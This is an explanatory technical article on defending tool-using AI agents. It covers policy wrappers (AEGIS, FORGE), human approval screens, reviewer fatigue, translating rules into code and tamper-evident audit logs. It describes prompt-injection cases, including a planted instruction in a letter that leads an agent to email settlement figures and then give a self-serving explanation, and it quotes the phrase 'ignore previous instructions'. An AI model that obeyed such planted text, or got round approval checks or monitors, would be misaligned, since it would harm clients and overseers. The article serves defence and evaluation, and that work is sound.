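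The sample policy against database writes also shows why normalisation matters. It matches words such as DROP and DELETE only in capitals, because JSON Schema patterns are case-sensitive. SQL accepts commands in either case, so "drop table" would pass this rule, though the second-stage scan might still catch it.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks they had assembled themselves, and it blocked all of them. It found commands nested 9 and 20 levels deep, and it treated one at 50 levels as suspicious because the extraction had reached its cap. It also flagged six of 500 benign calls (1.2%), all of them SQL queries with an OR in the filter, which resembles a common injection trick. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

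The perfect score is weak evidence about new attacks. The researchers took the attacks from published techniques and earlier benchmarks and wrote patterns for much the same techniques, so the test largely measures whether the patterns catch the attacks they were written for. Even for attacks drawn at random from the same population, a score of 48 out of 48 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. For kinds of attack that nobody has yet published, the score puts no bound on the miss rate. A real attacker can also reword a command after each refusal, which a test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss unseen variants.

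The rate of false positives may not carry over either. A lawyer might ask the documents agent for the letter in which a buyer told a supplier to "ignore previous instructions" about delivery. That search is legitimate but looks just like prompt injection. Messages full of personal data are normal in a hospital, but AEGIS's own example holds an outgoing email because it contains such data.

Microsoft's test of prompt-only rules needs the same caution. Microsoft used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and reported a violation rate of 26.67%. The post's wording suggests this means 12 of the 45 adversarial prompts, but 16 of all 60 would give the same rate. If it was 12 of 45, the true rate could be roughly 16% to 41% because the sample is small. Microsoft ran the test internally and didn't name the model in its post, so readers can't tell whether a current model would do better. The test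 also doesn't show how often instructions fail in a given firm.

### Tying an approval to one call

When the wrapper holds a call, a person decides whether to allow it, and the wrapper must then make sure that the call that runs is the one they approved. The simplest way is to store the normalised call, show the reviewer that stored version, and execute it without taking the arguments from the agent again. The wrapper can also attach a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the call changes. If a trader approves an order for 50 contracts and the agent then submits one for 500, the hashes differ and a new hold begins. An approval to send a file should cover the file's contents as well as its name. Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, the agent that sent its order 40 times could have done so with a single approval.

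A person's approval should expire, just as the agent's credentials do. A limit price of $2.40 that made sense at 10:00 may be a poor one by 14:00, and a laboratory result can arrive between a drug proposal and the physician's signature. The wrapper should also check the rules again just before the call runs, in case compliance has since banned the share.

When a call is held for a person, AEGIS pauses the agent, checks for a decision every two seconds, and stops waiting after five minutes. Yuan and colleagues don't state what happens to the call if no one has answered by then. It should fail, since silence isn't approval, and the agent should be told that nobody answered. A model told only that the call was "refused" might write in the patient's notes that the physician had rejected the drug. An unanswered hold can also harm a patient who needs the dose tonight, so a hospital's wrapper should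 pass the request to a second clinician well before it expires.

The requester and the approver must also be separate, so the agent should have no access to the approval function. If the order tool returns a confirmation token to the agent and accepts the same token back, the agent can approve its own order. The trader who gave the instruction can confirm that the agent understood her, but she is a poor judge of whether she should be buying the options, so the desk needs a different approver for large orders. Microsoft's toolkit offers approval by quorum, in which several people must agree.

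### What the reviewer sees

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. One example is an agent that may send an auditor summary totals only, and asks to send a file that it built earlier from raw invoices. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

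| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

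More information went with fewer unsafe approvals, but reviewers with the best screen still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The benefit of the consequence summary over the log is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the summary's advantage was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers with either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The reviewers were volunteers, not professionals guarding their own firm's money, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

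Most products show much less than that screen did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares existing approval systems, found that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that users' review played a part in 105. Of those, 31 involved uninformative prompts and 80 involved users who had switched the prompts off.

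For the options agent, a useful screen would show the trader's request in her own words, the exact order, its $12,000 cost, and the number of shares it protects. A line such as "5,000 contracts, covering 500,000 shares, against a holding of 5,000" makes the mistake obvious.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

A well-designed approval screen helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. So Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the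 same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the classifier. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers, so they may have been less careful than a trader or physician would be. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found more attentive reviewers, but participants who judged actions one by one still approved 40.3% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for (96 of the 238 they saw).

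Medicine has a much longer record of this problem. Prescribing software warns clinicians about interactions, allergies and doses, and clinicians can override the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review that has not yet passed peer review, reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% for interaction warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, covered more kinds of warning and found rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experience with the software doesn't seem to reduce overrides. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy warnings at two large medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6%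 in 2013.

Many of those overrides were right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides from each of the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction warnings most often. It found that 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate, because the clinician had information about the patient that the software lacked or because the warning was trivial. The other third put patients at risk of harms such as sharp falls in blood pressure. A high override rate reflects poor warnings as well as tired readers, and a clinician who has learned that most warnings are useless will dismiss the important ones too.

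The parallel with agents is imperfect. A physician who overrides a warning is keeping an order she wrote for a reason. When she signs a medication agent's proposal, she may have no prior view of the case, so she is less likely to notice if the proposal is wrong.

### Fewer and better holds

Time limits how many holds a person can review properly. At the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best screen, reviewing 200 holds a day would take nearly two hours. The first remedy is to stop holding calls for a person when a rule is enough to decide them. The desk's wrapper should deny an order for 5,000 contracts outright, because a hurried trader might approve it if it were held.

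However, it matters who writes these rules. In the experiment on user-authored policies, the rules that the initial sample of 94 people wrote for themselves blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. A firm's compliance staff might write better rules, but replacing an approval prompt with a rule doesn't automatically improve the decision.

Risk tiers limit interruptions to the calls that merit them. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed studies of warnings that signal their severity and of sending some warnings to pharmacists instead of physicians. Evidence on patients is limited; only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected measured clinical outcomes. If a physician must sign every medication order, tiers can't reduce the number of signatures, but they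 can make a repeat prescription at an unchanged dose quick to sign and show her the allergy list and kidney results when the drug is new and dangerous.

Another option is to ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each tool call. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, perhaps because a plan gives them something to judge. But a trader who approves a plan to "buy protection for XYZ" has not approved a quantity, so the limit on each order must still apply.

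A classifier can also decide which calls need a person, and Anthropic's now does this by default for many users. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

For actions that the firm can reverse, such as edits to a draft, a reviewer can check a random sample of allowed calls the next day, with time to read them. For actions that still need a hold, the firm can test reviewers, much as Anthropic's experiment did, by occasionally inserting a dummy request that they ought to refuse and that cannot reach the market or the patient. If reviewers catch only one in twenty of these requests, the firm should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and change the rule, the screen or the number of holds.

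## Rules that depend on earlier steps, and how written rules become code

Some calls look the same whether they are harmless or harmful. Suppose the law firm gives its documents agent an email tool, and the agent proposes a short message to the opposing party's lawyer. If the agent has read only that lawyer's letter, the message is probably a routine acknowledgement. If it has also read the client's settlement memo, the message may disclose what the client is willing to pay. A rule that distinguishes these cases needs the call's provenance, which is the record of the earlier inputs and results that influenced the call.

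*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that keeps this record while an agent works and applies rules to it before each action runs.

### Event graphs and labels that spread

FORGE stores every message, tool call and tool result as an event. It then builds an event graph by drawing an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The arrows follow a happens-before relation, an idea that Leslie Lamport published in 1978 for networks of computers. One event happens before another if the same program produced both in that order, if a program received the first before producing the second, or if the first is a tool call and the second is its result. If A happens before B and B happens before C, then A also happens before C.

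Timestamps can't replace this relation. If a different agent opens the settlement memo at 10:00 and the documents agent sends its email at 10:01, a log sorted by time lists the memo first. But if nothing passed between the two agents, no chain of arrows connects the events, and FORGE doesn't count the memo as an influence on the email.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases, in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". With shortened names, its rule against leaks looks like this:

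```
tainted(E) :- untrusted_input(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).

secret(E)  :- sensitive_input(E).
secret(E)  :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).

deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

The first line labels untrusted documents as tainted. The second is recursive and labels an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, however many steps back the taint began. The next two lines do the same for confidential material. The last line denies any message with both labels to an outside recipient.

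Here is the rule at work in the law firm, in a sequence adapted from the researchers' own example:

| Event | Tainted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| v0: The firm's standing instructions open the session | No | No |
| v1: The lawyer asks for a summary of the opposing party's letter | No | No |
| v2: The agent requests the letter | No | No |
| v3: The letter arrives, with a planted sentence asking for settlement figures | Yes, at source | No |
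| v4: The agent requests the settlement memo | Yes, from v3 | No |
| v5: The memo arrives | Yes, from v4 | Yes, at source |
| v6: The agent proposes an email to an outside address | Yes, from v5 | Yes, from v5 |

FORGE blocks v6. If the agent had never opened the memo, the email would be tainted but not secret, and FORGE would allow it. FORGE would also allow an email that is secret but not tainted, so the firm needs a separate rule for cases such as the agent misreading a name and sending the memo to the wrong client.

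The arrows record only possible influence. A model's output may depend on anything in its input, so FORGE links each output to the whole conversation that the model received. An agent that ignored the planted sentence therefore gets the same labels as one that obeyed it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tries to work out what actually influenced an action. On its developers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier label-based system. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. However, NeuroTaint analyses a run afterwards, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the agent from sending an email.

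The same graph can enforce required steps. In a test, FORGE blocked a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan had covered every recent edit, including the last one. A hospital could block any medication proposal that doesn't depend on the patient's current allergy list. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a rule language for such prerequisites and for limits on the cumulative effect of many calls.

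### What FORGE's experiments found

In the smallest test, which resembled the example above, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained an instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When only a prompt forbade leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented this in every trial under each of three policy settings, and the agent still completed a legitimate email task every time.

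A larger test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service cases with long written policies. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every prompt included the written policy, and in half the trials FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of it. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks.

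Blocking calls helps an agent finish its work because FORGE returns a reason with each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake, such as adding baggage that the customer never requested. The airline gain came entirely from the 33 combinations of task and model in which FORGE refused at least one call. Success in those combinations rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while it stayed at 84.8% in the other 117. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% on airline tasks, but Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

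Success on τ²-bench is also a poor measure of compliance, because the benchmark mostly grades the final state of the database. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity, but 13 of those trials received full marks.

In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 agents in a drug-safety system called MALADE assessed links between drugs and health outcomes. The policy required an agent to obtain a supervisor's approval before querying a drug-label database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. They answered all 15 questions correctly in both cases. FORGE raised the average running time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because the agents had to register and try again.

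The zero shows only that FORGE can enforce an order of steps, because little judgement went into granting access. The labels are public, and FORGE's refusal message included an instruction to keep calling the registration tool until it granted approval. For patient records, the approver would have to be able to refuse access.

The fourth experiment measured the drawbacks of security most directly. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The researchers ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times for each defence, using an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes the agent harder to distract.

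| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The FIDES rules block any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the conversation. FORGE's provenance rules are more selective. They check whether the user asked for this kind of action and whether its recipient or target came from the user's request or a trusted record. If the lawyer asks the agent to write to opposing counsel, the agent can do so even after reading opposing counsel's letter.

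For a law firm, that exception may be too broad. The published rules check the recipient but apparently not the body of the message, so a planted instruction could add settlement figures to an email that the lawyer did request. The firm could keep the stricter rule for opposing parties and hold emails to them for a person to review.

AgentDojo counts some blocked attempts as successful attacks. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded those, the attack success rate was 0.2% for the provenance rules and 0.3% for the FIDES rules. The remaining attacks persuaded the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. FORGE didn't stop them because it checks actions, and that answer involved no tool call.

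Newer models have replaced all of those used in the four experiments. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested models inside two protective agent designs, and every model resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even with policy enforcement switched off. The 14.1% baseline therefore probably overstates the danger these particular attacks pose to a current agent. But as with AEGIS's perfect score, results on a fixed list of attacks give little evidence about new ones.

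### The price in lost tasks

The provenance rules lowered the AgentDojo agent's ordinary success rate by 21.2 percentage points, so it failed about one in four of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Whether the protection justifies this loss depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose 100 of a firm's 10,000 sessions contain an attack. At the rates in the table, the rules would prevent about 13 successful attacks and lose about 2,100 tasks, or roughly 160 tasks for each attack prevented. A law firm might accept that to protect settlement figures, but few firms would do so to protect a meeting schedule. If a newer model already resists most attacks, the rules lose more tasks for each attack they prevent.

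Much of the loss comes from label creep. Labels spread to everything that follows and never disappear, so the longer an agent works, the more of its calls a rule will block. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 abstract tasks, without language models, to test how far a system's layout can limit this. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped. So did dividing the work among more agents, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No layout prevented the loss completely.

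The law firm could therefore use one agent for the opposing party's letters and another for the client's files. Eventually, though, someone will have to remove a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests human authorisation, or looser rules for documents whose source the system can authenticate. The model must not be able to remove labels itself. In *APPA* (2026), a design for recovering from blocked calls, the model can influence which recovery option the system tries but can't authorise it.

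### From a written rule to code

All these results assume that the Datalog rules express what the firm wants. Most firms start with prose, such as this invented rule for the options desk: "Orders must be reasonable in relation to the holding, and large orders need appropriate approval." A program can't evaluate "reasonable". Compliance might decide that the options may cover no more shares than the desk owns, which allows 50 contracts against 5,000 shares. It might define "large" as more than 20 contracts, and "appropriate approval" as the consent of a senior trader who didn't request the order. If a programmer or a model makes these decisions without telling anyone, the firm has a new policy that nobody with authority has approved. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which tests automatic translation of policy documents, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete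 or incorrect rules.

Some terms can't be defined by a threshold. In another FORGE test, an assistant could tell a manager when someone was free, but not why they were busy at other times. The rule called a language model to judge whether a reply gave away a reason, such as a medical appointment. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that clever wording could fool the model. If a mistake would be serious, the wrapper should hold the call for a person to review rather than rely on the model's judgment.

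Missing facts cause less obvious errors. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a rule that permits a drug when the patient is "not allergic" to it will also permit the drug if the allergy list never loaded. The rule must also require proof that the agent retrieved the list. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a study of assistants in cars, builds this requirement into some of its rules, which specify the tool that fetches the fact, the field to read, the comparison to make and the action that must follow. One rule reads the position of every window and creates a required action for each value above 20.

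Written rules can also conflict. Suppose the firm's risk policy requires the desk to protect large holdings, and compliance bans all trades in XYZ. Software in which a ban always overrides other rules will refuse the protective puts. That result is predictable, but it puts the desk in breach of the risk policy, and someone with authority over both rules has to decide which takes priority. Automated analysis can find many such conflicts before the rules take effect. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents open-source tools for verifying how a set of Cedar policies behaves.

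Rules change too, so each piece of code needs a link to the sentence it implements and the dates when it applied. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) keeps the identifier of the source sentence with every rule, so when a regulator amends a sentence, the firm can find the code it affects. Translating the whole document again with a model is riskier. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which turns plain-language access rules into Rego, warns that repeated runs on the same text can produce different rules. Retranslating the document after one paragraph is amended could therefore change the code for another. The firm should store the approved code as the official version and review every change to it.

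### Written by hand, drafted by a model, or proved

Writing rules by hand takes skilled labour, and experts make mistakes too. One FORGE rule let an agent delete "the largest file" on request and identified that file from a directory listing. FORGE's developers then found that an agent could read the listing again after the deletion, when the next file had become the largest, and delete that one as well. A search that returned only the attacker's choice of file also made that file count as the largest. The developers had to add a second rule that refuses the deletion if any listing in the session shows a different file as the largest.

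A model can draft rules faster than a person can. Palumbo and colleagues compared model-drafted rules with their own hand-written version of an airline policy. They had a model translate the policy five times, and their software checked that every requirement had a rule and that every rule came from a requirement. A model without access to the source then described each rule in English, and the software compared that description with the original. Finally, the researchers revised each translation until its decisions on recorded cases matched those of a model acting as judge, except where they decided the judge's label was wrong.

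On three tasks kept out of the translation process, with five trials each, the hand-written policy scored 100%. The translated policies averaged 89.3% and ranged from 66.7% to 100%. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main error was a misplaced condition that required an approved reason for every cancellation, whereas the airline's policy required one only for cancellations under travel insurance.

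All five translations had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. The judge had classed all three attempted cancellations in the recordings as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed. The same model served as both judge and translator, so a misreading shared by the two roles would have produced no disagreement. Three tasks are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the experiment shows how a bad rule can pass a test that looks thorough.

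Giving the model a smaller task can limit such errors. In the access-control study that keeps sentence identifiers, the model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence. Ordinary code turns the forms into a policy, and before enforcement begins, a person reviews any rule that the automatic checks flag.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, April 2026) proposes mathematical proof instead. Compliance officers would write rules in English, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, would translate them into Lean 4. Lean 4 is a programming language whose core program, the kernel, can check proofs. The system would treat each proposed trade as a statement to prove, and block the trade if the kernel can't verify that it satisfies the rules.

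Rashie's sample rule bars trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If that capital is $1 million, the limit is $100,000. The $12,000 order for 50 puts passes, and the mistaken $1.2 million order for 5,000 contracts fails. The English wording, however, could limit either each trade or the day's total. If the agent sends the $12,000 order 40 times, all 40 comply under the first reading, while the ninth breaks the limit under the second. Lean can prove that trades comply with whichever reading the translator chose, but it can't prove that the formal rule matches the law or the firm's intention.

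Rashie calls part of this problem "formalization drift", in which the translator maps a term to the wrong symbol and the kernel then approves a forbidden action. The paper still claims that firms will be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" and that the design satisfies the US market access rule. It reports no experiments that could support either claim.

Rashie's speed figure of about 5 microseconds per verification is also borrowed, from AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. AWS measured the time a Lean model of Cedar took to evaluate one test input, not the time needed to check a proof about a trade. Cedar's production code took 7 microseconds per input. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling its models took 185 seconds.

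A proof adds little to an ordinary comparison when the rule is a limit of 100 contracts. Proofs are more useful for questions about a whole set of rules, such as whether any combination of permissions could let a junior trader exceed the limit. A firm can answer these questions before deployment, when speed hardly matters.

### Testing before enforcement

Even formally verified code needs testing, as AWS found with its own access controls. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the company replaced the engine that decides on requests to its cloud services. AWS wrote a formal specification of the old engine's behaviour, proved 52 properties of it, and proved that the new code matched it. It then ran the new engine in shadow mode, on real requests but with no effect on the outcome. During 2023 it went from comparing the two engines'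 decisions on 0.1% of requests to comparing them on 100%. The comparison exposed rare cases that the specification had missed, and it took eight versions before the two engines agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> samples.

A firm with a new rule has no old engine to compare it against, as AWS did, so its staff need to label a sample of past calls as acceptable or not. The firm can then replay those calls through the rule and examine every disagreement with the labels. For a provenance rule, the old logs must include what the agent had read before each call, not just the tool names. The sample also needs plenty of legitimate calls of each type, which the airline recordings lacked. Even if the rule wrongly refused none of 300 legitimate calls, its true rate of wrong refusals could still be about 1%.

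Shadow mode comes next, because current traffic may differ from the logs. AgentCore's log-only mode does this, and AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to apply it to a single rule while the others remain in force. New rules are active by default, so a developer who forgets the setting will enforce an untested ban at once. In shadow mode the agent never receives the refusal, so the firm can't tell whether the agent would correct the call, give up or try another route. The firm can find out by running a trial with dummy accounts.

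Rare cases may not turn up in either test, so somebody has to write them. For the options desk, these would include orders for 100 and 101 contracts, an order with no quantity, and two orders that are acceptable separately but too large together. Each exception to a rule needs a case in which only that exception makes the call legitimate. A case with a permitted cancellation but no approved reason would have exposed the airline error. Rules about earlier steps also need cases with the same events in a different order, such as an approval that arrives after the call it was meant to authorise. The firm should add any wrong refusal it finds to these cases and rerun them all each time the policy changes.

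## What the audit trail records and how alteration is detected

A firm can replay past calls through a new rule only if its audit trail recorded everything the rule needs. Investigating a complaint requires the same completeness. If the log shows that the options agent placed an order at 10:04 but not who approved it, an investigator cannot determine from the log whether the desk followed its approval rule. Nian and colleagues state as a small theorem that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, the log cannot show whether the rule was followed, however many events it holds.

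### The fields of a usable record

| Field | Question it helps an investigator answer |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which program acted, and which copy of it? |
| Human identity | For whom did it act, and in what role? |
| Model and prompt version | Which model produced the call, under which standing instructions? |
| Tool and its version | Which function did the agent ask for? |
| Full arguments | What exactly would the call do? |
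| Facts the policy relied on | Which holdings, roles or test results did the check use? |
| Policy version | Which rules were in force? |
| Decision | Did the wrapper allow, deny or hold the call, and under which rule? |
| Approver | Who released a held call, and with what authority? |
| Result | What did the other system report? |
| Synchronised time | When did each step happen, and in what order? |
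| Correlation number | Which entries in other systems belong to the same action? |

Suppose the desk holds any order above 20 contracts until a senior trader approves it. A trader named Chen asks the agent to protect the XYZ shares, and a senior trader named Ruiz approves the order for 50 puts. The wrapper might then write this record just before it releases the call:

```json
{
  "entry": 48211,
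  "type": "intent",
  "correlation_id": "desk1-20261203-0047",
  "time": "2026-12-03T15:04:27.318Z",
  "agent": "options-agent 3.2, copy 1",
  "requested_by": "chen (options-trader)",
  "model": "example-model-2026-11-18",
  "prompt_version": "options-desk-19",
  "tool": "place_order 2.4",
  "arguments": {
    "contract": "XYZ put, strike 90, expiring 2027-01-15",
    "side": "buy", "quantity": 50, "limit_price": 2.40
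  },
  "facts": { "xyz_shares_held": 5000, "xyz_banned": false },
  "depends_on": [48198, 48203],
  "policy_version": "desk-rules-14",
  "decision": "hold (over 20 contracts), then allow",
  "approver": "ruiz (senior-trader), 15:04:21Z"
}
```

The log needs to record the facts behind each decision because they can change later. Under the desk's rule, options may cover no more shares than the desk owns. In the morning it owns 5,000 shares, exactly the number that 50 contracts cover. If the desk sells 2,000 shares at noon, an auditor who looks up the current holding will find 3,000 and wrongly conclude that the morning's order broke the rule. The "depends_on" field lists earlier entries that the model had read, which provides the provenance needed to check rules about earlier steps. The model field should hold a dated version, since a provider may switch a general name such as "latest" to a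 new model overnight.

An approver's name is useful only if the record also shows their authority to approve. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It lists better evidence, including the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and the escalation route.

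Clocks on different machines drift apart. If the broker's clock runs two seconds behind the wrapper's, the broker may appear to have accepted an order before the desk sent it. Synchronising the clocks reduces this problem, and the correlation number solves most of what remains. The wrapper sends this number with the order and the broker stores it, so an investigator can match the two entries whatever their times.

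### One entry before the call and another after it

The sample record has no result because the wrapper wrote it before the call ran. It is an intent record. When the broker replies, the wrapper adds an outcome record with the same correlation number:

```json
{
  "entry": 48212,
  "type": "outcome",
  "correlation_id": "desk1-20261203-0047",
  "time": "2026-12-03T15:04:28.005Z",
  "result": "accepted by broker as order 88121; not yet traded"
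}
```

The wrapper writes an intent record before it sends an order, so the order appears in the log even if the wrapper crashes while waiting for the reply. If it wrote only one record, after the reply, that crash would leave no trace of the order. An intent record without an outcome record means the result is unknown, because the log looks the same whether the wrapper crashed before sending the order, the broker accepted the order but the reply got lost, or the reply arrived just before the log's disk filled up.

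The firm should therefore run a regular job that lists intents without outcomes, ask the broker about each correlation number, and add an outcome record that includes how the firm learned the answer. For the medication agent, someone has to check the patient's chart, because the drug order may already be there for a nurse to act on. For the documents agent, it is safest to assume that the model received the text.

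Approvals and retries have a similar ambiguity. If the log contains no approval, either nobody approved the call or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. A hold with a start marker but no end marker would show that something is missing. They describe this as an open measurement problem.

### Replaying a decision and re-running a model

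With the arguments, facts and policy version on record, an auditor can run the same order through the same rules and should get the same decision, because a Cedar rule depends on nothing else. If the replay gives a different decision, either the record is incomplete or the wrapper did not apply the recorded version of the rules. Replay doesn't work for rules that rely on a language model's judgement, so the wrapper has to store the judgement itself.

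Re-running the agent's model may not reproduce its original output. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, a hosted model can answer differently because the provider processes requests in changing groups, which slightly alters the arithmetic. The provider may also have withdrawn that version of the model. If the model proposes 50 contracts today, that doesn't disprove a record that it proposed 5,000 last month. The log must store the model's original output because the firm can't reliably regenerate it later. Re-running is still useful for estimating how often a mistake occurs, for example by giving the model the same request 100 times and counting the orders that confuse shares with contracts.

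Many models also write out reasons for a tool call. Suppose a letter in the documents agent's input contains a planted instruction to send settlement figures to the opposing lawyer. The agent emails the figures and explains that it wanted to "provide complete context". The same model wrote that explanation, which may not describe the computation that produced the call. An agent that followed a planted instruction might also follow an instruction to hide it. An investigator could learn more by removing the planted instruction and running the task many times. If the agent then stops sending the figures, the instruction probably caused the email.

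The firm should still keep the stated reasons, because a reviewer may have relied on them, but label them as the model's statement.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

All of this assumes nobody has changed the log. A hash can tie an approval to one exact call, and it can also expose a change to a record. SHA-256, a common standard, turns text of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

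If the firm stored each record's hash beside it, someone who edited the record could simply replace the hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each calculation:

h(n) = SHA-256(record(n) joined to h(n−1))

The chain starts from an agreed value h(0), such as 64 zeros. Substituting the first two steps into the third gives:

h(3) = SHA-256(record(3) joined to SHA-256(record(2) joined to SHA-256(record(1) joined to h(0))))

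So h(3) depends on all three records, and each later hash depends on every record up to that point. The software must write every record in one fixed format, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash even if nobody had tampered with the record.

Suppose Chen broke the rules by approving her own order, and someone later changed the approver's name to Ruiz. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

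| Record | Text now in the log | Stored hash | Hash the auditor recomputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order held: 50 XYZ puts, requested by Chen | 4e1a | 4e1a |
| 2 | Approved by Ruiz (originally "Approved by Chen") | b7c0 | 19d5 |
| 3 | Accepted by the broker | 62f8 | a03e |

The hashes stop matching at record 2. If the editor replaces b7c0 with 19d5, record 2 passes but record 3 still fails, because record 3's stored hash was calculated from b7c0. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every later hash.

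Anyone who can overwrite the whole log can produce a new chain that passes every test, because the formula contains no secret and an ordinary computer can work through a million records in seconds. Deleting the latest records is even easier. Without record 3, the first two records still form a valid chain, and the log seems to end earlier.

The chain also can't show that a record was false when it was written. If a faulty wrapper writes "approved by Ruiz" when nobody approved the order, the chain will protect that entry from alteration like any other. And it has no entry for an action that bypasses the wrapper, such as an order a script sends directly to the broker. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS doesn't cover calls that bypass its library.

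### Signatures, outside anchors and Merkle trees

A digital signature is made with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. AEGIS links its records in a SHA-256 chain and also signs each one with a key specific to the agent, using Ed25519, a common signature method. Someone who can edit the database can then rewrite the chain unnoticed only if they also have the private key, so that key belongs in a separate signing service that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can control.

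Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a log from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They place AEGIS at level 3. But a signed log still passes verification if its last ten records are missing or if the key's owner has rewritten it. The scale needs a further level for logs in which someone outside the firm can detect such changes.

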